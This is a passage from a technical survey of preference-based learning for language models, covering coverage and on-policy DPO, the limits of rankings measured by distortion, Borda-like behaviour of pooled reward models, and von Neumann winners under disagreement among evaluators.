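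Judging only totals can also greatly increase the number of episodes needed when the learner relies on the reward having a simple form. Chen and colleagues construct two-step episodes with rewards that depend on $d$ features. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. With only totals, the problem is as hard as one where the reward stays at zero until a weighted sum of features passes a threshold. Almost everything the learner tries has the same total, so comparing two attempts would usually give a random result. The reward for each step contains information about which direction to search in, but adding the rewards together removes it.

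Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, obtained a positive result for a broad class of smooth environments. In each round, the learner runs two policies from the same starting point and receives one answer about which episode was better. Both the rewards and the effects of actions must vary smoothly, in a way described by a known kernel (a function that measures how similar two situations are). The regret after $K$ rounds is then at most of order

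$$\kappa\,K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of the episode length. The number $b$ is greater than 1 and increases with the smoothness of the environment.

Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero, so one bit per episode is enough for the learner to converge on the best policy's return. But convergence may be very slow. With $b=3$, the exponent is 5/6, so halving the bound on average regret takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for regret of order $\sqrt K$. The factor $\kappa$ also grows exponentially with the length of the episode, because the difference between two total rewards can be as large as the number of steps. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

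A developer who can restart an episode halfway through can also assign credit by finishing the episode many times from the same point. This gives an estimate of each step's advantage, which is how much better the step is than what the current policy would do on average. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, works as a reward for individual steps and leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the expected return after each step (the Q-function) instead can fail, because summing it over an episode counts a reward at the end once for every step leading up to it.

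### Outputs that the comparisons don't cover

If no comparisons link two groups of responses, the reward model can't score both groups on the same scale unless it can transfer what it learned about features they share. Sparse data cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent kind of answer once in 2,000 attempts, and the ideal policy would write it half the time. A thousand pairs drawn from the starting model contain 2,000 answers, so on average only one is of this kind, and a single comparison gives little evidence of how good it is.

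Coverage describes how well the compared outputs represent those that the trained policy will produce. A simple measure is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the same response, which is 1,000 here. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure $C$, never larger than this ratio, that compares how much the features of responses vary under each policy. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the starting model needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the error in the policy's parameters below $\varepsilon$. This limit applies to both RLHF and DPO because it comes from the information in the data.

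### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers can improve coverage by collecting comparisons in rounds. After each round, they train the policy, use it to generate new responses and ask people to compare those. Kim and colleagues analysed the simplest version, which uses the ordinary DPO objective in each round and adds nothing to encourage exploration. A policy that has learned something produces good responses more often, so the next batch of comparisons contains more information about them. A type of response that appeared once in 2,000 attempts might appear once in 50 after the first round and once in 4 after the second.

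The total number of comparisons is then about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac R\varepsilon\right)$$

where $R$ limits how far the ideal policy's parameters can be from those of the starting model. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 5,000, compared with 100,000 for a fixed dataset, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first batch still has to contain roughly $C$ comparisons. If the starting model almost never produces a good response, sampling from it again won't help until one turns up.

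The analysis suggests dividing a budget so that the early batches are large, because coverage is poor at first, and the last batch is large, because the developer wants precision. Batches in between can be smaller if coverage improves fast enough. In experiments on language models, Kim and colleagues also found that collecting fresh data worked better than using fixed data, with steady gains from round to round.

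They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of responses, chosen in advance to represent all the features evenly. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each are then enough, whatever the coverage of the starting model. This requires a list of known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, so it is hard to apply to a large language model.

These results assume that the policy has a simple mathematical form, that rewards have a limited range and that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. People take a long time to answer many rounds of questions, so developers may use another language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to that model's preferences. More rounds would bring the policy closer to those preferences, including any biases.

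### Can a learner just follow its best guess?

Learning algorithms often add a bonus for options they have little data on, because an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest current estimate may never discover a better one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty can make this bonus unnecessary. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the policy that is best under the current estimates and one from the reference model. People compare the two, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

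This works because the penalty keeps the probability of every response that the reference model can produce above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy changes each response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The learner therefore keeps sampling alternatives without deliberate exploration. Chen and colleagues' setting had no such penalty, which is why their learner could get stuck.

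The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards. Without it, a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from the best response to another, and the loss is proportional to the error. With it, the probabilities change only slightly, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The squared error after $t$ comparisons is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\ln T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. For a fixed dataset with good coverage, the number of comparisons needed falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove these rates for Bradley–Terry and for preferences that no reward function can describe.

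The regret bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is large when $\beta$ is small. Kim and colleagues report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is about 22,000, and the corresponding factor in the Bradley–Terry bound for fixed data is about 80 billion. The guarantee is therefore meaningful mainly when the penalty is strong. It also measures regret against the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the best policy without it. In small simulations with six possible responses and $\beta=1$, following the best guess led to only slightly higher total regret than methods with a bonus.

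Wu and colleagues also tested a variant of best-of-N sampling, in which the learner generates several responses and submits the most promising one for comparison. For preferences without a reward function, choosing the best of three gave about the same rate of learning as the simpler method. Larger values of N could help when good responses are rare. If an excellent response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a set of 64 samples contains it 6% of the time. But if a reward model picks the most promising response, it may discard the excellent one before any person sees it. The result of comparing the best response with the worst tends to be predictable, so comparing two of the best is usually more informative.

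### When RLHF and DPO differ

RLHF and DPO use the same comparisons, and Jia and colleagues prove error bounds of nearly the same form for both. When the comparisons have good coverage and the models are flexible enough to represent the right answer, neither method has a large statistical advantage. The two methods can differ a great deal on responses that nobody compared.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 45%, B 45% and C 10%. People compare only A and B, and their answers show that A's reward is 1 higher. With $\beta=1$, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy produces A $e\approx2.7$ times as often as B. The loss doesn't depend on C at all, so these two policies fit the data equally well:

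| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 66% | 7% |
| B | 45% | 24% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% |

RLHF has no evidence about C either, so the reward its model assigns to C is a guess. But if A's reward is 1, B's is 0 and C's is anywhere between them, the best penalised policy produces C between 6% and 14% of the time. RLHF differs in calculating the KL penalty on responses the policy itself generates, including ones people never compared. This takes extra computation but no extra human judgements. If the reward model could give C an unlimited reward, RLHF would lose this protection.

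Jia and colleagues rule out Policy 2 by assumption. Their theorem for DPO requires every candidate policy to give each trajectory a probability within a factor of $e^{V/\beta}$ of the reference model's, where $V$ is the range of returns. In this example the limit is 2.7, and Policy 2 multiplies the probability of C by 9. DPO training starts from the reference model and changes it gradually, so it may well stay close to Policy 1, but the loss function doesn't guarantee this.

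RLHF also searches a class of reward functions that must contain the true one, whereas DPO searches a class of policies that must contain the best one. For single responses, each reward function corresponds to exactly one penalised policy, so neither search is inherently larger. In a long task, a simple reward can require complicated behaviour. For example, a game may award one point for reaching the exit of a maze, while the best policy has to find the way through. Learning the reward may then take far fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly, because the policy can be learned from practice runs scored by that reward.

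Fresh data reduce the gap between the methods. If DPO arrived at Policy 2, about 180 pairs in the next batch of 1,000 would compare C with A or B, which is plenty to show whether C is far worse than the others.

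## Can unlimited, error-free rankings still select the wrong model?

Suppose people could rank every possible response to every prompt without error. These rankings would be enough if a system could learn its answer to each prompt separately, because it could always give the top-ranked response. But a language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so a change that improves some answers can make others worse. The developer has to choose between models that are each better on some prompts and worse on others, and a ranking of the responses to one prompt doesn't show how much that prompt matters compared with another.

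Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an advantage worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, an advantage worth 0.2 each. B wins on two prompts out of three, but A is better by 99.6 in total.

### The compromise that never comes first

Rankings can mislead even when every prompt matters equally. Suppose a model has three strategies for maths problems and can't tell in advance which one a problem needs. Strategy A uses algebra and strategy B uses geometry. Strategy C tries one approach, checks the result and switches if it fails. C always works, but its answers are longer, so each is worth 0.9 instead of 1.

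| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value | Points for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives 2 points for first place on a problem, 1 for second and 0 for last. The Borda count selects A, although C is worth 35% more.

RLHF behaves much like this rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that if a Bradley–Terry reward model has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward, it ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores (their average win rates). Our model can't tell the three problems apart, so they act like a single prompt with three voters. A beats B on two of the three problems, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two. The rewards that best fit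 these win rates are 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B, so training would favour A.

A reward model that scored each problem separately wouldn't solve this, because the choices don't show where C lies between the best strategy and the worst. The same was true in Wang and colleagues' example with error-free evaluators. If the reward model puts C halfway on each problem, at 0.5, C's total is 1.5 and A still wins with 2.

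Counting the rankings differently doesn't help either, because the rankings are the same whether C is worth more or less than 2/3 on each problem. C is the best strategy if it is worth more, and A is the best if C is worth less. A rule that selected C would be right in the example above, but if C were worth only 0.1 on each problem, the rule would earn 0.3 instead of the 2 it would earn by selecting A.

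Limited capacity can also cause mistakes in the reward model itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the fitted reward model can score the worse of two responses higher even if every evaluator chose the better one. The model must fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, so many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. For example, if a reward model scored answers only by length, and longer answers usually won, it would give a low score to a short answer that everyone preferred.

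### Identical rankings, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which response is better on each prompt can select the most preferred model for every possible combination of available models and preferences.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and wants model 1, while the other cares more about the second and wants model 2. Their comparisons are identical no matter how many are collected, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. The theorem doesn't depend on disagreement among evaluators, since each dataset reflects a single developer's preferences.

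Whitfill and Slocum also work out exactly what a developer needs to know. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ put all possible models in the same order if and only if

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and some amount $b(x)$ for each prompt. The amount $b(x)$ is the harmless ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues found, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. The scale $a$ has to be the same for all prompts. Doubling the rewards on medical prompts alone leaves every ranking of responses unchanged, but it can change which model is best.

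Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training trades off performance on some prompts for performance on others by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair of responses starts with the same loss, $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The loss on a pair ends above that only if training made the rejected response more likely relative to the preferred one. The 27% is therefore the share of validation pairs on which training moved the model in the wrong direction. A trade-off between prompts could cause this, but so could ordinary failure to generalise or inconsistent labels.

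In a separate check, Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time. If each labeller independently gives the majority answer with the same probability, that probability is about 79%. With data this noisy, even a model that had learned the majority view perfectly would end with a higher loss on about 21% of pairs. Rising losses on the pairs used for training would be better evidence that the model lacked the capacity to satisfy all of them.

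### How large can the loss be?

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that rankings can select the wrong model, but not how much worse that model might be. Theorists measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

To calculate distortion for a language model, we can treat post-training as routing. Suppose pretraining has given the model $m$ capabilities, such as different ways of solving a problem. The model sorts each query into one of a limited number of internal representations, and the representation determines how often it uses each capability. Post-training can change how the model sorts queries and which capabilities it uses for them, but it can't add new capabilities.

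For any pretrained model of this kind, and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, there is some objective for which the distortion is at least of order $\sqrt m$. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, as long as there are far more queries than capabilities and internal representations, and the model has limited ability to sort the queries. It also holds if the values of the capabilities add up to 1 on every query, which prevents any query from having much higher stakes than another. Distortion is measured against the best model that training could have produced from the same starting point, so the loss comes from missing information and not from limited capacity alone.

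A simple case shows how the proof works. A model has 100 capabilities and can't tell any queries apart, and the queries fall into 10 equal groups. Capability 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, capability 2 ranks first for queries in group 2, and so on. The remaining capabilities rank in the same relative order for every query.

The algorithm sees these rankings and decides how often to use each capability. At least one of the 10 favourites must get 10% of the use or less. Suppose it is capability 7. Now choose the hidden values as follows:

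- On queries in group 7, capability 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing.
- On all other queries, every capability is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the right order.

These values fit the rankings perfectly. A model that always used capability 7 would provide an average value of about $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$ per query. The algorithm's model provides at most about $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$, so the best model provides 5.7 times as much. With $m$ capabilities and $\sqrt m$ groups, the same argument gives a ratio of about $\sqrt m/2$.

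Real models can distinguish many queries, so the full proof assigns queries to groups at random. If there are enough queries, some assignment leaves the groups almost evenly mixed in the model's internal representations, however the model sorts the queries. The argument above then applies within each representation.

Noisy choices don't always help. Suppose people choose between two options with values $u_1$ and $u_2$, and pick the first with probability

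$$\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

This is also a form of the Bradley–Terry model, but the win rate now depends on the ratio of the values instead of the difference. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a win rate of 90%, as do values of 0.009 and 0.001. The developer can't tell from the win rates that the first query has 100 times as much at stake. The distortion can be of order $m$, which for 100 capabilities could mean a loss factor near 100 instead of near 10. This bound is larger than the one for error-free rankings because some queries can now matter far more than others.

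### Why the logistic link gives a different answer

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' proof that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons. Their theorem assumes a known link function that depends on the difference in reward, and a developer who wants to maximise the total of that same reward. Under these assumptions, win rates measure the reward gaps on every prompt in the same units, so the developer can add them up.

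In the maths example with the logistic link, A would beat C 52.5% of the time on problems 1 and 2, and C would beat A 71.1% of the time on problem 3. Converting these rates back into gaps puts A ahead by 0.1 on each of the first two problems and C ahead by 0.9 on the third. The total correctly puts C ahead by 0.7.

A developer who fitted the logistic curve to choices based on ratios would recover the logarithm of each value plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the underlying value, so the constant that was harmless under the logistic link becomes a different scale for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that this ambiguity is harmful.

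Lopsided comparisons remain a problem even when the logistic link is correct. If the evaluators in the maths example were 100 times more sensitive to differences, the developer would need well over a billion comparisons to be confident that C's lead on problem 3 exceeded A's two leads combined. Evaluators may be this consistent when they can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Do evaluators penalise backtracking?

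Strategy C resembles backtracking, where a model stops to question or redo part of its work. Backtracking makes answers longer, but it can fix a solution that has gone wrong. Models also seem to use it as a general precaution. When researchers had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to a small set of reasoning problems, most of it corrected no error. R1 questioned steps that were already right or abandoned methods that were working. A model that can't tell when it needs to backtrack can get the benefit on hard problems only by also writing longer answers to easy ones.

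The researchers then tested whether preference labels would discourage this behaviour. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, 10 times per question. Where possible, they paired two correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then judged each pair, following either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to choose the better response.

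The main test compared the longest available backtracking answer with the shortest direct answer. A second test used the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length.

| Benchmark | Instructions | Preferred the direct answer (main test) | Preferred the direct answer (shortest of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | InstructGPT-style | 78% | 72% |
| MATH | Short | 94% | 78% |
| LiveBench | InstructGPT-style | 52% | 56% |
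| LiveBench | Short | 70% | 70% |

The preference is clear on MATH, but the evidence from LiveBench is weaker because the published percentages imply only 27 usable pairs. With the InstructGPT-style instructions, they imply that the evaluator chose the direct answer 14 times and the backtracking answer 11 times in the main test, a difference that could easily be chance.

Preferring the direct answer is reasonable when both answers are correct. The preference does harm only if it leads training to suppress backtracking on problems where the model needs it. Suppose backtracking always reaches the right answer and the direct strategy does so 80% of the time. If evaluators prefer the direct answer in 78% of cases where both are right, and always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, backtracking wins $0.8\times0.22+0.2=37.6\%$ of comparisons. Training that followed this win rate would favour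 the direct strategy despite its lower accuracy. Backtracking would win a majority only if the direct strategy were right less than 64% of the time.

The experiment didn't include any training, so it can't show whether this happens in practice. It also doesn't show whether people judge as Gemini does. Repeated self-correction might annoy people more than Gemini's judgments suggest, or it might reassure them.

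Studies suggest that people find such reasoning hard to follow. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind answers to questions about time, with 25 rating each of four kinds. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 on a five-point scale for how easily people could follow each step, while short, correct reasoning generated by an algorithm scored 4.84. Yet training on R1's reasoning produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models tested, and the algorithm's reasoning was among the least useful. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself.

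But neither study asked people to choose between two answers, so they don't show that people who find a piece of reasoning hard to follow would prefer a different answer. Evaluators who see only the final answer wouldn't notice the backtracking. Developers can also reward correct answers directly when a program can check them. The risk is greater for tasks such as research reports and travel plans, where people have to judge the result and a careful method may look needlessly slow.

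### How much does this matter outside the worst case?

These proofs use objectives chosen to be unfavourable. In the example with 100 capabilities, the distortion is large because almost all the value lies in the one group of queries that the algorithm neglected. A real objective is unlikely to be this unfavourable.

A test by Whitfill and Slocum gives an idea of a more ordinary case. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which whole model they preferred. In a sample of 401, DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 83% of the time. Training on how much labellers would pay for each improvement raised this to 90%. Choices alone were therefore usually enough to favour the right model, though three prompts leave much less room for conflict than the millions a chatbot answers.

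Average losses can still be large under some conditions. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies elections in which each voter's value for each option is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Here, the voters are prompts and the options are strategies. If the values are spread evenly over any range that doesn't go below zero, even choosing a strategy at random achieves at least half the best possible total on average, which limits how much can be lost by relying on rankings.

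But if successes are very rare, every rule that uses only rankings does badly on average. Caragiannis and Fehrs consider a case where each strategy scores 1 for success or 0 for failure on each prompt, with only about one success expected across all prompts and strategies. With 100 strategies and about 2,800 prompts, the best strategy's expected total is at least 0.63, while the strategy selected by any ranking rule has an expected total of at most 0.04. The evaluator has to rank the strategies even on prompts where all of them fail, and these arbitrary rankings hide the one that reflects a success. This case is extreme too, but it shows that distortion can be high without an adversary who knows the algorithm.

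### Larger models and simpler goals

As models grow, they can tell more queries apart and have fewer trade-offs to make. In the maths example, a model that could recognise each kind of problem would use A on the first two and B on the third, earning 3. The rankings would be enough to teach it to choose this way.

The full version of the theorem for error-free rankings takes this into account. If there are $N$ queries, $Z$ internal representations and $F$ ways for the model to sort queries into them, the distortion is at least of order

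$$\min\left\{\sqrt m,\;\frac{N}{\sqrt{N(\log F+Z)}+Z}\right\}$$

The second term reaches 10 only if the number of queries is at least 100 times $\log F+Z$. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters could have a $\log F$ as high as 11 billion, so the theorem might guarantee a tenfold loss only with more than a trillion queries. Far more prompts than that are possible, but the proof also requires the preferences for different queries to be unrelated, and similar prompts usually call for similar answers. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that large models lose this much.

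Training needs cardinal information even when the model has unlimited capacity and can treat every prompt separately, because the KL penalty also makes the size of each reward gap matter. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a medical prompt, and the safe answer's true reward is higher by 10. If error-free comparisons lead the reward model to assign the same gap of 2 to this prompt and to a trivial question of style, then with $\beta=1$ the trained policy gives the dangerous answer 12% of the time. With the true gap, it would do so about once in 22,000 responses.

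The problem largely disappears if success is close to all-or-nothing and evaluators may declare a tie. In the maths example, an evaluator who cared only about correct answers would call A and C equal on the first two problems and prefer C on the third, so C would correctly come out ahead of A. Every win then represents a difference of the same size, which is also why Gajane and Urvoy's comparison game is easy when gains are 0 or 1.

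Forcing evaluators to pick a winner can bring the problem back. If they break ties in favour of the shorter answer, A wins on the first two problems and the original rankings return. Developers could instead tell evaluators to declare a tie unless one response is substantially better, but this works only where a simple standard of success captures most of what matters.

Developers may also want finer distinctions between successful attempts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method for training software agents. The method groups attempts at a task by outcome, compares attempts within each group and converts the results into Bradley–Terry scores. The scores apply only to attempts at that task, so they can help a model learn which of two working solutions is better, but not whether a better solution to one task is worth a mistake on another.

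## What do comparisons determine when people disagree?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. That can fail even if every person is perfectly consistent. In an example from *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), three people rank the same three options:

- The first ranks them A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
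- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose three people compare A, B and C, and two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. No reward function fits it, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each two-thirds majority implies a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

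Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward function can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if each labeler draws a ranking at random and no response is overwhelmingly more popular than the others.

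That second result depends on having a fixed number of labelers. In the random model, the win rates of an unlimited population fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so cycles appear only because chance reverses some small majorities in a finite group. A cycle among poor responses is also harmless if everyone prefers some response outside it. Cycles matter more when they persist in a large population and involve the best responses, as they would if three equally large groups held the rankings above.

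### A mild majority and an intense minority

Comparisons can also fail to show which response is better on average, even when there are only two. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

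Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and including the information lowers utility by 1 point for each of them. If it gives each low-income student 10 points, average utility rises by 1.2. If it gives them only 1 point each, average utility falls by 0.6. In both cases, 80% of users vote against including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons, however many it is given. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about prompts of unequal importance has the same structure, with prompts in place of people.

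How often one person makes mistakes can reveal the size of the utility gap between two options. Noisy choices still don't solve this problem in anonymous data, because a 50% win rate could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that people disagree strongly. In the table below, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the utility gap by 10.

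| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intense minority (31.6% of people) | A is worth 1 and B is worth 0; they nearly always choose A | B is worth 1 and A is worth 0; they nearly always choose B |
| Mild majority (68.4%) | B is worth 0.1 and A is worth 0; they choose A 27% of the time | A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0; they choose A 73% of the time |
| A's overall win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average utility of A | 0.316 | 0.068 |
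| Average utility of B | 0.068 | 0.316 |

If each person answers once, the data are the same in both worlds, but the best response in one is the worst in the other.

### Pooled reward learning follows the Borda count

As in the maths example, a flexible reward model with unlimited comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for data pooled from people who disagree, if the pairs are chosen at random. It follows from the condition for the best fit. For every response $a$,

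$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ when $a$ is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the actual number. If the two differed, changing $r(a)$ would improve the fit. Predicted wins rise with $r(a)$, so responses that win more often get higher rewards.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when everyone shares the same Bradley–Terry rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it also matches if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

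Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of people who choose between summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
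| Borda score | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Its lead is tiny, so a policy with a substantial KL penalty would treat the three lengths almost equally. With a very weak penalty, it would nearly always write medium summaries.

Borda scores also depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In another example, one type of person values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response is best on average. A reward model ranks it above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below the first if the third makes up 4%. More data wouldn't correct this, because the example already uses exact win rates.

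To see how often this might happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. They inferred the rewards from an assumed model of choice, so these figures show how sensitive the method is, not how often real reward models pick the wrong response.

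The Borda count can also encourage people to misreport their preferences. If someone's favourite response has one strong rival, they can help the favourite by voting against the rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the alternative.

### A policy that no other policy beats

When majority preferences form a cycle, there is an alternative to fitting a reward. The von Neumann winner is a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If $\pi^*$ is the winner and $\pi$ is any other policy, then

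$$P(y\succ y')\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{on average, with } y\sim\pi^*,\; y'\sim\pi$$

In the cycle with three people, the winner produces A, B and C a third of the time each. A slightly less even example shows how the winner differs from RLHF. Suppose two people rank the responses A > B > C, one ranks them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B with 80% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%.

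A has the highest Borda score (60%, compared with 50% for C and 40% for B), so RLHF with a weak KL penalty would almost always produce A, even though 60% of people prefer C to A. The von Neumann winner produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. It wins exactly half the time against any single response, but 20% of its answers are B, although 80% of people prefer A to B.

A von Neumann winner always exists, and it doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Wang and colleagues explain that it is also the best policy when people follow a reward-based model and outcomes aren't random. With random outcomes, it may not be the best policy. In the earlier example, a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome beats the sure outcome in 50.5% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner would choose the gamble even if its expected reward is lower.

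Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Google DeepMind, searches for this policy. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then sets up a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. A von Neumann winner is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric. Their method repeats three steps:

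1. The policy produces several responses or trajectories.
2. A person or preference model compares every pair.
3. Each response receives its share of wins as a reward, and a learning algorithm updates the policy.

If the learning algorithm has regret $R_T$ after $T$ rounds, the average of the $T$ policies is within $2R_T/T$ of a von Neumann winner. If the regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$.

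This guarantee covers the average policy, not the latest one. In a cycle, a policy that mostly produces A will learn to produce C, then B, then A again. The average can converge while the policy keeps changing, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer deploys only the latest version.

A KL penalty can stop this circling. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves that an algorithm for the penalised game converges exponentially fast if its step size is right. The speed depends on how far people's preferences are from any that a single reward could produce. When that distance is small, the first step of one natural version of the algorithm approximates RLHF, using each response's average preference score against the reference model's responses as its reward. The second step corrects for the part of people's preferences that no reward can fit, and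 later steps change little. Two steps may therefore give most of the benefit when cycles are weak.

Learning without a reward can require more human effort. With the preference-to-reward interface of Wang and colleagues, the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the number of practice runs. But their algorithm for finding von Neumann winners uses one comparison for each pair of runs, and in a finite environment the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A trained preference model can supply those comparisons instead of people.

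Liu, Long and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it mixes at least three responses whenever no single response beats all the others (again assuming no ties). But if 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the von Neumann winner always produces it. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would therefore never mention the grant, however much low-income students needed it. The von Neumann winner depends only on win rates, so it gives strong preferences extra weight only if they already make people's choices more consistent.

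### How much average utility can each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst-case loss when people disagree. They assume that every person's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(s\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

The number $s$, which they write as $\beta$ and call the temperature, measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. Distortion is the same worst-case ratio as before, but with utility averaged over people instead of prompts. The comparisons are unlimited and all concern the same prompt, so the loss isn't due to a shortage of data or a failure to generalise.

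If each person answers only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac s2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For large $s$ this is about $s/2$. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model.

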